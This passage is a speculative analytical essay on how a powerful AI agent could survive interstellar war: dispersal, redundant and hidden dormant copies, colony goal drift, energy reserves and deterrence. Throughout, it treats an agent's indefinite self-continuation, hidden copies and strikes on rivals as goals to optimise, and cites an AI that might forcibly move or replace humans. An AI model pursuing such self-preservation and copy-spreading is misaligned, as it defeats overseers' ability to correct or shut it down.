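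Probes are the only threat against which converting all matter has a clear advantage over leaving it alone. An agent that has used every asteroid and comet leaves no spare matter for an intruding probe to consume, whereas scattered habitats leave probes more places to hide between them. However, the advantage comes from occupying and watching the matter, so sensors or fuel depots would work as well as processors.

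### Dense cores and diffuse civilisations

According to Millidge, fast, powerful minds need compact hardware, but a civilisation built around such dense cores is easy to destroy from far away. A diffuse civilisation is very hard to harm (attacking one, he writes, would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog"), but it thinks more slowly as a whole.

As a swarm spreads out, the area that a rival has to burn grows faster than the signal delay, which helps the defender. In a swarm 1,000 times as wide as a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the delay is 1,000 times as long, at 11.5 days, but the area is a million times as large. Local modules and independent design jobs would work almost as well as before, but the agent could no longer have a whole planetary system's worth of processors work closely on one problem.

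Spreading out also means giving up starlight. At 1,000 AU a habitat gets a millionth of the light that reaches Earth, so it needs its own fuel or a power beam from collectors near the star. Millidge accepts some fixed collectors as long as the defender treats them as expendable and keeps its minds elsewhere.

An agent that stays dense in peacetime can't rely on scattering when war comes, because a beam arrives without warning. It can't rely on spotting the weapon beforehand either, because a swarm of lasers that sends power around a galaxy in peacetime looks the same as one built to attack. Scattered habitats are vulnerable too. Charles Cockell says in Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) that a single large hole in one can kill everyone inside. The same article reports Janne Korhonen's argument that an attacker can never be sure of killing everyone,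 and that a few survivors could rebuild, learn from its weapons and strike back. This danger is much greater if the enemy has spread out.

### The case for the attacker

Millidge makes the strongest concession to the attacker. He says that offence and defence are much more finely balanced between neighbouring planetary systems than between galaxies, and that the defender keeps only a small advantage. The attacker can aim better because its information is years old instead of millions of years old, and its projectiles have more clutter to hide in. Sandberg also expects the balance to change with scale. Close to the Earth, lasers, missiles and debris can easily reach everything. Greater distance makes attack harder, though better engines may make it easier again between stars. On the largest scales, the expansion of space eventually puts enemies out of reach.

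Others think space favours offence in general. In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares interstellar war to the early nuclear age, because attacks can come from any direction, each one is devastating, nothing reliably stops them, and they are hard to see in time. An attacker can bury lasers in an asteroid aimed at a planet and cool them with the asteroid's ice. The asteroid may lose every exchange with the planet's defences and still succeed if it lasts until impact. A rival could also throw rocks from the defender's own outer system, so the defender wouldn't know whom to strike back at. Gwern therefore expects pre-emptive strikes.

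He makes a good case about planets, though he admits that a planet can also have thicker armour, bigger lasers and oceans to cool them. His claim that shattering an incoming moon achieves nothing holds only close to the target. If the defender breaks up a projectile at 0.9c when it is a light-month away, and the pieces drift apart at 100 metres per second, they will be spread over hundreds of thousands of kilometres by the time they arrive, and most will miss. Sandberg answers this kind of worry by pointing out that even a fast rock can hit only a target whose position is predictable. A habitat that moves 100 metres aside may escape it, unless the rock can steer.

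Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, reaches a similar conclusion from military theory. On Earth, defenders usually benefit from nearby supplies, concealment and fortified positions. He argues that space removes these advantages and so favours whoever attacks first and keeps the initiative. He is writing about near-future conflict between states, where both sides' satellites depend on the same planet. Between stars, the defender regains its supply advantage because its mines and factories are nearby, while the invader's are light-years away.

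The critic accepts the overall conclusion about galaxies but makes a more damaging objection, that Millidge assumes two equal sides when equality is unlikely. According to the table of burning times, a neighbour with one star would need 23 million years to burn the region occupied by an agent scattered across a light-year. A galaxy-wide rival with $10^{35}$ watts to spare could do it in 33 days, without fresh information or sharp focus. An agent facing such a rival would have to spread over hundreds of light-years, and adding processors at home would not help.

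A rival that wants resources may decide not to attack. Millidge and Wiblin both argue that a war between established galaxies would use up more than the winner could gain, so even a machine built only to make paperclips would do better to stay at home. They make an exception for an attacker that hates what the other side is doing. A rival might also attack out of fear, and an agent that converts its whole system because it fears a rival can expect the rival to fear it too. The argument about resources fails anyway against a weak neighbour, because an attacker would use only a few hours of starlight to remove a future competitor.

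Both say that young civilisations are the easiest victims. Everything humanity has built is on or near one planet, whose position is easy to predict. Wiblin takes some comfort from the fact that nobody has burnt the Earth in the last billion years, which suggests that no hostile galaxy-wide civilisation is close by. An agent in the middle of converting its planets is similarly vulnerable, and its work is also visible. A rival 4.2 light-years away would see the work begin after 4.2 years, and its beam could arrive 4.2 years later. By then, an agent using the Sun's whole output to take Jupiter apart would be about 5% of the way through.

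## Spreading copies

A beam with the power of one star could ruin a shell of computers within hours or days. An agent with a working copy of itself around another star would survive the loss. But every copy takes up room that could hold something new, so the value of copies depends on how often they fail and how long the agent wants to last.

### A backup or twice the data

Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Galaxy brain problem*, a message to a mailing list, compared two stores of the same size. One holds $N$ items, each with a backup, and the other holds $2N$ items with no backups. All items are equally valuable, and each stored copy fails with probability $p$ per period. Without backups, items disappear at a rate proportional to $p$. With backups, an item disappears only if both of its copies fail together, so the rate is proportional to $p^2$. If a store's value is the number of surviving items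 added up over time, then with suitable units the two stores have produced, by time $t$,

$$W_{\text{backup}} = \frac{N}{p^2}\left(1-e^{-p^2t}\right), \qquad W_{\text{none}} = \frac{2N}{p}\left(1-e^{-pt}\right).$$

In the long run these approach $N/p^2$ and $2N/p$. The first is $1/(2p)$ times the second, so the backed-up store is worth more whenever $p$ is below one half. At a failure rate of 1% it is worth 50 times as much.

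A day later Sandberg added that the store without backups does better if the system's lifetime is short compared with $1/p$. By his formulas, the backed-up store does better only after about $1.6/p$ periods, or 160 periods at a failure rate of 1%. An agent that expects its war to end long before then would do worse by backing up everything. It should still back up its own mind and goals, which are worth far more than the billionth simulation of a weapon.

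The formulas also assume repairs, which provide most of a backup's value. The rate $p^2$ is right only if the system detects each failure and makes a new copy from the survivor before the survivor fails too. Without repairs, an item with a backup lasts on average only 1.5 times as long as an item without one, so a store without backups, which holds twice as many items, does better.

### How slowly the number of copies can grow

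Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked whether anything can survive for ever if every copy of it is mortal. Suppose that each copy dies with probability $\mu$ in each period, independently of the others, and that the survivors replace the dead before the next period begins. With $n(t)$ copies in period $t$, all of them die together with probability $\mu^{n(t)}$, so the chance of surviving for ever is

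$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\mu^{n(t)}\right).$$

If the number of copies stays fixed, every factor is the same number below 1 and the product shrinks to zero. For $P$ to be positive, the factors have to approach 1 quickly enough. For any $x$ between 0 and ½,

$$e^{-2x} \le 1-x \le e^{-x}.$$

Putting $x = \mu^{n(t)}$ and multiplying over all periods shows that $P$ is positive if the sum of the terms $\mu^{n(t)}$ is finite, and zero if the sum is infinite. (A few early terms may be above ½, but they only multiply the result by a positive constant.) Now let $n(t) = c\ln t$. Then

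$$\mu^{c\ln t} = t^{-c|\ln\mu|},$$

and the sum of $t^{-s}$ over all periods is finite exactly when $s$ is greater than 1. The agent therefore has a chance of lasting for ever if $c$ is greater than $1/|\ln\mu|$. Rounding to whole copies doesn't change this, though the agent must start with at least one copy, because $\ln 1$ is zero.

The number of copies needed stays small because it grows only logarithmically. If half of all copies die in every period, $c$ has to exceed 1.44 for the agent to have any chance of surviving forever, which comes to about 30 copies after a billion periods. If $c$ is twice that, the probability of losing every copy in period $t$ is $1/t^2$, and an agent that joins the schedule at period 1,000, with 20 copies, survives forever with a probability of at least 99.9%. It would need 60 copies by period one billion.

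An agent needs few new copies to maintain their number if each copy is fairly safe. Sandberg and Armstrong give the long-run rate of copying as $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of copies lost each period. This can't be right, because it rises as copies become safer. A fraction $1-\mu$ survives each period, so the survivors have to multiply by $1/(1-\mu)$ to restore the original number. That is a factor of 2 when half are lost and about 1.01 when 1% are lost. The space within reach grows cubically, which leaves room for far more copies than the agent needs.

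Most agents do not need to last for ever. About $\ln(T/\delta)/|\ln\mu|$ copies are enough to keep the total risk below $\delta$ over $T$ periods, where $\mu$ is the death rate per period. With a 1% death rate, eight copies keep the risk over a billion periods below one in a million.

A similar calculation appears in the online discussion of *AGI and lock in*, a paper on how long institutions run by AI could remain stable. It assumes that an agent keeps its data at five sites, that each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and that the agent replaces a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is $10^{-15}$, so the chance that at least one is always working over a billion years is about 99.96%. Each site also stores every bit five times to correct memory errors, which makes 25 copies in all. An agent could easily store a few essential files this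 way, but so much redundancy would be a heavy burden for its everyday computing.

Replacing a lost colony takes decades even between neighbouring stars. News of the loss takes 4.2 years to reach a colony 4.2 light-years away, and a replacement ship travelling at a tenth of light speed takes another 42. A "period" in the formulas has to be at least that long, and $\mu$ is the chance of losing a colony during it. If colonies last 10,000 years on average, $\mu$ is about 0.5% for a replacement time of 50 years. Replacement between the Milky Way and Andromeda would take millions of years, so $\mu$ would be almost 1. Copies in distant galaxies therefore can't maintain each other, and each needs spares nearby.

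### Being many and being smart

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) contrasts two ways to survive. A population can make many varied, independent copies, as living things do, or a single intelligent system can avoid death by predicting its surroundings. He calculates that data have a 28.9% probability of surviving forever even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing each year, provided the owner replaces failed copies and adds one more every year.

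He compares the strategies in a simple game. On each turn the environment is safe, deadly or neutral, and the player chooses whether to take part without knowing which. Taking part on a safe turn lengthens the player's life, and taking part on a deadly one ends it. Suppose odd turns are safe, except for odd multiples of 999, which are deadly. A single player has to work this out before turn 999 to survive. A varied population can survive without understanding the rule, because some members happen to sit out that turn and then repopulate, whereas a thousand identical players would all die together.

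Eubanks sees another problem for the single system, which must be able to change its own program to cope with new conditions. It might then delete its rule against self-destruction. No general method can predict whether a self-modifying program will do so, which is a form of Alan Turing's halting problem. Eubanks therefore lowers the system's chance of survival by the halting probability of a randomly chosen program, a number nobody can compute. That step seems unjustified, since an agent's program isn't random and the agent can limit itself to changes it has proved safe. Eubanks mentions a project to build tools that would check 99.9% of the programs people write. Copies don't remove the problem, because if one deletes the rule, identical copies that meet the same conditions will too.

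An agent can both spread to many sites and become smarter. Suppose learning lowers each site's risk over time as $t^{-\alpha}$. A single site can last forever only if $\alpha$ is above 1. With $n$ sites, where the survivors replace any lost sites every period, the combined risk falls as $t^{-n\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ only has to be above $1/n$. Five sites could therefore survive with $\alpha$ just above 0.2, a rate of learning at which a single site would eventually be lost.

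Adding copies also reduces risk much faster than adding processors appears to. By Hoffmann's law, moving from an Earth-mass shell to one made from all the planets would remove about 21% of an agent's errors. If each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed and the sites fail independently, adding a second site removes 99% of the risk of losing everything.

### Causes that copies share

If a shared cause destroys every copy with probability $r$ in a period, the total risk is

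$$r + (1-r)\mu^n,$$

and no number of copies can bring it below $r$. To have a chance of lasting for ever, the agent must also reduce $r$ over time, fast enough that its sum over all periods is finite. The result for five sites depends heavily on this. If a disaster that destroyed all of them came only once every billion years on average, their chance of lasting a billion years would fall from 99.96% to 37%.

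Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that affect every component. The table applies this assumption to colonies that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given period.

| Colonies | Chance of losing all, independent failures | Chance of losing all, 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
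| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 10,000 |

Colonies beyond the third add almost no protection. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in reality to be causes of loss that the copies share. These include faults in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, so they suggest keeping several independent systems for that job. Partial correlation between losses is much less serious. In their example, if half the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, the agent needs about twice as many copies.

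A hostile message that exploits a flaw in shared software can travel at the speed of light and work equally well on every copy that reads it, however far apart the copies are. Distance helps if the survivors hear that a colony has failed before the same message reaches them. It gives no protection against a fault that clocks trigger everywhere on the same date. *AGI and lock in* names hacks that cause worldwide damage as the main uncertainty in its argument that a dominant institution could protect itself.

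Variety is the natural remedy, but experiments with language models suggest that it is hard to get. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, let ten copies of a small model bet on the answers to questions. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

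independent ones. The correlation was 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4, and markets of 40 did no better than markets of five. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth 2.2. Part of the cause was training on preferred answers, which in one family of models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

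These models answered quiz questions, and the formula measures how well errors average out, not the chance that every copy fails at once. Still, the results suggest that training copies to be competent and loyal to the same goals, as an agent would want, may also give them the same weaknesses. The agent might do better to vary the copies' hardware, operating systems and sources of information, and keep only their goals identical.

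An attacker can create a shared cause of loss by waiting until it can strike every copy at once. The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody describes an AI that hides from a rival on Earth until it has confirmed that it has found all the rival's processors and backups, then destroys them in a single strike. If an attacker has a 90% chance of having found any particular copy, and the searches are independent, it has a 35% chance of having found all of ten copies but only a 1% chance of having found all of 44. A. Nobody accepts that hidden, dormant copies could escape, but expects the attacker to predict likely hiding places, so the agent should choose some hiding places at random. Waiting is also risky for the attacker, since its target may found new colonies faster than the attacker can find them.

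Hiding copies makes repairs harder. To replace a lost colony, the others have to know where it was and stay in contact, and a captured colony could then reveal the rest. Each colony could instead know only a few neighbours, or the agent could give up repairs and let colonies start new ones without reporting where. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives replication faster than failure as the condition for this to work. If colonies fail at rate $d$ and start new ones at rate $b$, a line starting from $n$ colonies dies out with probability $(d/b)^n$, a standard result that holds when $b$ is greater than $d$ and there is room to grow. Ten colonies that each start two others in an average lifetime would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of dying out, even if none ever sent a message.

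Distance is the main protection against simultaneous strikes and natural disasters. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how one civilisation could colonise every galaxy within reach, gives nearby supernovas and gamma-ray bursts as reasons to spread through a galaxy. Distance also forces an attacker to search more sky and aim more weapons, but it makes the strikes easier to time. News of an attack takes ten years to travel between two colonies ten light-years apart, so the attacker can strike them up to ten years apart and still surprise both.

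### Copies that become rivals

A colony may survive but no longer side with the agent. Error correction keeps stored data intact, but *AGI and lock in* points out that it can't prevent changes that arise from correct processing. A working colony has to learn about its surroundings, and that learning may change its goals if they aren't cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking.

The work proposes several safeguards against drift. The agent can frequently reset its systems to a tested state, have several systems do the same task, and let supervisors check decisions without seeing information that might corrupt the supervisors themselves. Colonies too far apart to consult each other can carry identical rules for settling their differences if they ever meet. These measures seem likely to make drift rare, but frequent resets would erase much of what a colony had learned about its enemy, and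 supervisors with the same design may share the same flaw. The work also assumes an institution with no serious competitors, and makes an explicit exception for alien civilisations.

The route of expansion also affects how likely a colony's goals are to drift from those of the original culture. Armstrong and Sandberg favour sending probes directly from home to distant targets instead of hopping from star to star. At most two steps would then separate any colony from the original culture. If each step carried a 1% chance of changed goals, the chance of drift would be about 2% after two steps and 63% after 100.

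Researchers have studied the same danger in self-replicating probes, mostly to explain why astronomers see none. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that limited resources and lifespans always favour designs whose copying errors eventually build up uncontrollably and destroy them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* replies that reliable copying of the probe's instructions removes this problem. Even if some probes mutate and start to prey on others, the prey usually survive. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled predators and prey on a network of stars and found many stable outcomes with large numbers of prey. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that prey survive because predators also have to stop to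 make copies, so they never catch up with a wave of unmutated probes that started earlier.

Such models are less reassuring for an agent than for an astronomer, because the astronomer only wants to know whether any probes remain, while the agent also wants its own probes to leave each other alone. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests letting probes treat slightly altered copies as their own kind, so that small mutations don't lead them to attack each other. It also warns against linking the search for raw materials to the recognition of kin, because one mutation could then produce a predator that feeds only on its relatives. Eubanks doubts that a good design exists, because probes that can't change may fail in unexpected conditions and probes that can change may return and compete with their maker.

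A colony whose goals have changed is what the agent feared, an independent agent around another star, and it knows the agent's plans. If each of 20 colonies has a 1% chance of drifting that far, the chance that at least one does is 18%. An agent that sees only a 1% chance of meeting an alien rival would therefore be more likely to face an enemy from among its own colonies.

Captured copies are dangerous for a similar reason. *AGI and lock in* describes how testers could learn an AI's real motives by running thousands of copies in different situations and inspecting their internal computations. A rival that captured one colony could do the same to learn how every identical colony was likely to react. Encryption protects a dormant copy only if the key is stored elsewhere, and then the copy can't wake up on its own.

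Adding active copies therefore reduces the total risk only up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, and adds a 0.01% chance that drift or capture will ruin the whole agent. The total risk is about 1% with two copies, 0.13% with three and 0.05% with four, and it rises with each copy after that. Dormant copies are safer in this respect, since a mind that isn't running can't change its goals. They also give off almost no heat, which makes them harder to find. An agent could run a few colonies and hide a much larger number of dormant copies, each able to detect when the active ones have gone.

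### What a launch takes

Dispersal takes very little material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Their smallest self-copying machine weighs 30 grams, a guess based on seeds and acorns, and their largest weighs 500 tons, based on a 1980 design by Freitas. A fixed launcher brings each probe up to speed, so the probe carries only the fuel for stopping. With the 30-gram machines, fusion rockets and a speed of 0.8c, the whole project takes as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours. With the 500-ton machines, it takes 11,400 years of the Sun's output, mainly because of the fuel.

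An agent that only wants colonies around nearby stars can travel much more slowly. By the rocket formula in "Eternity in Six Hours", a 500-ton factory that brakes from 0.1c with a fission engine needs a ship of about 6,300 tons. At the paper's efficiencies of one third for the solar collectors and one half for the launcher, one launch uses about 45 microseconds of the Sun's output. A million launches would use 45 seconds of that output and about as much matter as a ball of ice 2.3 kilometres across.

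Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. If the fission engine extracted half as much energy from its fuel, a ship that brakes from 0.5c would need to be about 300 times heavier. A ship that brakes from 0.1c would need to be less than three times heavier, so the slower design, which takes less energy, is also less sensitive to engine efficiency. Dust is thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies, but an agent could lose 99 of every 100 ships and the launches would still take only a tiny share of its resources.

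Colonies build the rest from local material. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for our own system, machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, turn rock into more collectors, and use the added power to dig faster. If it takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors, the machines dismantle Mercury in just over 31 years and surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm. The swarm uses less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets. This schedule requires fast, fully automatic factories, and Freitas's machine would be far too slow.

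An agent can therefore spread copies and convert most of its planetary system at the same time. If it used all the matter outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium for computing, a million launches would reduce its computation by at most four parts in $10^{14}$. Even a very small increase in its chance of survival would justify that loss, so a good argument against launching must rest on the danger that copies will drift or that an enemy will capture them. If the agent launched just before it began taking Jupiter apart, its first colony could have a complete swarm around a star 4.2 light-years away after about 73 years, when the work on Jupiter would still be less than half done.

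## Keeping matter and energy in reserve

A million colony ships would take no more matter than a small comet, so an agent that has launched them still has to decide what to do with its planets. If it leaves a tenth of their mass unconverted, it loses at most 10% of its computation. Raw matter is worth keeping if it does more for the agent's safety than the lost computation would have done.

### What raw matter can do

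Ice is the most versatile material to keep in reserve. Warming a kilogram of it from the temperature of the outer planets, melting it and boiling it away absorbs about 3 million joules, roughly three times what it takes to ruin a kilogram of processors. If a habitat's walls weigh a ton per square metre, adding a ton of ice per square metre to the outside would let it last about four times as long in a beam. The agent could also cool its lasers with the ice, or extract the hydrogen and fuse it. Rock and metal can block dust, serve as projectiles and be made into replacement parts. A desperate agent could also use its computers as shielding or melt them down for material, but it would then lose the computers.

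Habitats also need propellant, because an engine has to throw something backwards. If a habitat starts with mass $m_0$, expels material at speed $v_e$ and ends with mass $m_1$, its speed changes by

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}.$$

At an exhaust speed of 100 km/s, expelling 1% of the mass as propellant changes velocity by $100 \times \ln(1/0.99)$, or about 1 km/s. Supplying the energy takes far less mass, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough to expel about 130,000 kilograms of propellant at that speed.

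An unpredictable path is good protection, and *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) recommends one even for ships travelling close to the speed of light. If a habitat 4.2 light-years from its rival changes its velocity by 1 km/s, a beam with the Sun's power would need about a week to burn everywhere the habitat might be. Using 10% of the habitat's mass as propellant changes its velocity by 10.5 km/s and raises the search time to two years. The search time grows roughly with the square of the propellant mass, so a second ton of propellant adds more protection than the first, at least until the propellant outweighs the habitat. With processors around a single star, a second ton adds less protection than the first.

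The protection lasts only until the rival sees the new course. A habitat that changed its speed by 1 km/s every 8.4 years would use up half its mass as propellant in about 580 years, so it needs a stock of ice or rock to replace it.

### Deciding later

An agent that holds raw matter can still choose what to make from it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Let $p_i$ be the probability of attack $i$, and $S(a,i)$ the chance of surviving it if the matter has taken form $a$. An agent that waits to learn the attack can pick the best form each time, while one that converts now has to pick a single form for all of them. The option value is the difference:

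$$\sum_i p_i \max_a S(a,i) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\, S(a,i).$$

The value of the option to wait is never negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three attacks are equally likely: a hostile message, which calls for more computers to analyse it; a beam, which calls for armour; and a swarm of self-replicating probes, which calls for interceptors. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving if its last tenth of matter is in the right form and a 60% chance if it isn't. In the first period it can convert that matter irreversibly or wait. In the second it learns which attack is coming. Converting in the first period gives an average survival chance of 70%, whichever form the agent chooses. Waiting gives 90%, so the option is worth 20 percentage points.

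Late conversion is usually worse because it is hurried. If it gives only 85%, the option to wait is worth 15 points, and the agent should convert early only if it is more than 83% sure which form it will need. Beams are a bigger problem because they arrive without warning. If the agent can't turn its reserve into armour in time, waiting gives 60% against a beam and about 77% on average, an advantage of less than 7 points. Ice already surrounding the habitats avoids this problem because it works as armour without conversion.

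The example slightly undervalues computers. A computer built early can work for centuries on designing better armour, and the agent can later recycle some of the computer's material. Building processors is therefore only partly irreversible, although the agent cannot recover fuel it has burnt.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues make the most ambitious case for storing energy. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after sleeping through a hot summer, is that advanced civilisations have already gathered their resources and are waiting for the universe to cool. By the Landauer limit, a joule can erase more bits at lower temperatures. The cosmic background is now at 2.7 K. In about a trillion years, it will have cooled so far that the temperature of space settles at about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ K, a permanent minimum caused by the accelerating expansion of space. A joule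 could then erase $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now, and the mass-energy of the Earth would power more computation than all the mass-energy in the observable universe would today.

They expect the real gain to be smaller. Below about $10^{-8}$ K, quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors, so further cooling helps less. An agent that started then, in about 270 billion years, would gain a factor of roughly $3 \times 10^8$. A machine's own waste heat also keeps it warmer than the sky. In one of their examples, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies burns all its ordinary matter within $10^{33}$ years, in case protons decay after that. It runs at $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ K, which makes each joule go only about 350,000 times as far as at today's background temperature. (They give a total of $10^{80}$ erasures for this case, but their formula yields about $10^{90}$.)

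Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that an agent loses nothing by starting now. The original argument assumes that the disorder, or entropy, which erasure removes from the memory has to go into the sky, but the universe is full of matter that could absorb it. Given a hot body and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold one until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits this can erase is

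$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{k \ln 2},$$

where $S$ is the entropy the matter has now and $S_{\max}$ the most it can hold with the same energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. Afterwards the agent still has lukewarm matter, which it can keep insulated and use as a heat source once the sky is colder, so it still collects the bonus for waiting.

Bennett and colleagues show that early erasures needn't reduce what the agent gets later if it keeps its waste heat. They don't show that it can have the $10^{30}$ now. If the agent lets the heat escape into a warm sky, it "eats the seed corn". They conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down to an even temperature.

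A shell of computers at 394 K wastefully radiates all its heat into space. This hardly matters with starlight, because the star would have radiated the energy away anyway, so both papers imply that the agent should use starlight freely. They differ over stored fuel, which Sandberg and colleagues would leave alone and Bennett and colleagues would let the agent use as long as it captures the heat. That is difficult in a war, because fast computation produces more heat than slow computation, and the agent can't recover the energy it puts into a laser or projectile.

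A huge reward for waiting might seem to make an agent too miserly to defend itself, but it shouldn't. Suppose the agent has energy $E$, spends $x$ of it on defence and survives with probability $S(x)$. If each joule it saves will be worth $G$ times as much later, its expected value is

$$G\,(E - x)\,S(x).$$

$G$ multiplies everything, so it does not affect the best choice of $x$. An agent with a 90% chance of survival should spend 1% of its store if that raises the chance by at least 0.91 percentage points, whether $G$ is 10 or $10^{30}$. A large $G$ is a reason to cut spending on everything except survival.

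### Guarding the store

The background temperature falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 14 billion years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the agent's yearly chance of losing its store is below about one in 14 billion.

An agent can restore lost data from a surviving copy, but it can't back up fuel in the same way, because replacing a lost ton of hydrogen takes another ton from the reserve. If the agent spreads its fuel over a thousand depots, a single attack is much less likely to take everything, but the average loss stays the same unless the depots are also harder to find or hit. The agent has to protect the fuel itself, which requires sensors, weapons and some computers.

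Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic guards to stop invaders and to keep younger civilisations from using up the resources, perhaps by forbidding them to launch self-replicating probes. The defender's equipment is already there, but an attacker can bring in forces from further away over time. In Sandberg and colleagues' rough model of such a war, the effort needed to conquer a territory grows with the square of its radius, while its value grows with the cube. A territory ten times as wide would then offer ten times as much value per unit of effort, so a large reserve may be more tempting than a small one.

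They also mention scorched earth, in which the defender destroys its stores so that an invader gains nothing. This might discourage a thief, but an enemy that wants the defender dead would welcome it. In their reply, Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling sky gives civilisations an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including cold, inert matter. Two agents that did so would want the same matter, which suggests even more conflict.

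### Saving the star

The largest reserve in a planetary system is the star itself. The Sun has about 740 times the mass of all its planets, so an agent that had turned every planet into computers would still have most of the system's matter left. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues in a LessWrong post that a superintelligence trying to last as long as possible would ration its star's hydrogen, since smaller stars burn their fuel more slowly. The author assumes that brightness varies as $M^{3.5}$ and lifetime as $M^{-2.5}$, where $M$ is the star's mass, so a star that lost half its mass would be about 11 times dimmer and live 5.7 times as long. The author warns that dimming the Sun would freeze the Earth, and that even an AI built to preserve humanity for as long as possible might therefore move people by force or replace them.

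LessWrong's moderators marked the post as not quite meeting their standard for new users, and it contains errors. It applies a rule to the Sun that it gives only for stars of 2 to 20 solar masses, and it states that the cosmic background is slowly warming. But the idea of prolonging a star's life is older than the post. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) traces it to 1985, when Hubert Reeves proposed mixing fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core, perhaps with humanity's nuclear weapons, and David Criswell described how to industrialise the solar system and make stars last longer.

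Criswell's method, star lifting, removes gas from the star's surface. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculate how much gas to remove so that a planet receives the same amount of light as its star ages. For the Sun this is about $2 \times 10^{19}$ kilograms a year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Removing this much would add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's main-sequence lifetime and use between 0.03% and 3% of its output, depending on the method. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) simulates removing 0.13 solar masses over 5.1 billion years, using about 1% of the Sun's power.

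A threatened agent has good reasons not to dim its star. A star 11 times dimmer would power a sixth as much computation in the same shell, and a laser an eleventh as strong. Dimming the star may also save very little energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light during its life, so an agent that expects to convert matter completely into energy loses almost nothing by letting the star shine. The saving matters much more if fusion is the best energy technology the agent will ever have.

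The star cannot supply much matter in an emergency either. Lifting one Earth mass of gas from the Sun would take nearly a century, even with the Sun's whole output and perfect efficiency.

### Striking second

Some of the reserve could be weapons for use after an attack, in the hope that the threat prevents the attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", and that this capability was far from automatic. Many people in the 1950s thought that nuclear weapons had made a great war almost impossible, because each side could destroy the other. But the attacker chooses the moment and may destroy most of the defender's weapons before they leave the ground. Wohlstetter calculated that if the United States kept ten bombers at ten separate places, in very strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving a large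 Soviet missile attack would be about one in a million.

In his account, a retaliatory force must meet six requirements. It must be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, decide to strike back and communicate the order, reach the enemy with enough fuel, get through the enemy's defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered or scattered. An agent that has put everything into one shell of computers fails the second requirement, surviving the attack.

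Wohlstetter thought dispersal alone was too expensive. A squadron of bombers cost about half a billion dollars, and a missile that could destroy it cost $16 million. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had an advantage of about ten to one. Between stars the balance looks better for the defender, because launching a small dormant ship takes only the energy a star emits in a tiny fraction of a second, and the attacker has to find the ship. The closest equivalent in his time was the submarine, which he rated highly for survival, but he worried that submarines might never receive the order to fire.

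*Colder Wars* suggests keeping a fleet silent in deep space, listening to a regular broadcast from home. If the broadcast stops, the fleet retaliates. Alternatively, the agent could keep heavy objects moving towards its rival but slightly off course, ready to turn and hit it. The second plan seems dangerous, since the rival might mistake it for an attack already under way.

The fleet also needs its own energy, because an attack that ruins the home shell cuts it off from starlight. Accelerating a thousand-ton projectile to a tenth of light speed takes at least the energy from fusing 700 tons of hydrogen, and reaching nine tenths takes about 180,000 tons. A completely secret fleet could still retaliate, but the fleet can deter the rival only if the rival knows it exists, though not necessarily where it is.

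### Threats that take years to carry out

Korhonen (2013) argues in *MAD with aliens?* that long delays help deterrence. Nobody has to keep weapons ready for immediate launch when they take decades to arrive. The attacker also has to work from old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information about its target would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived.

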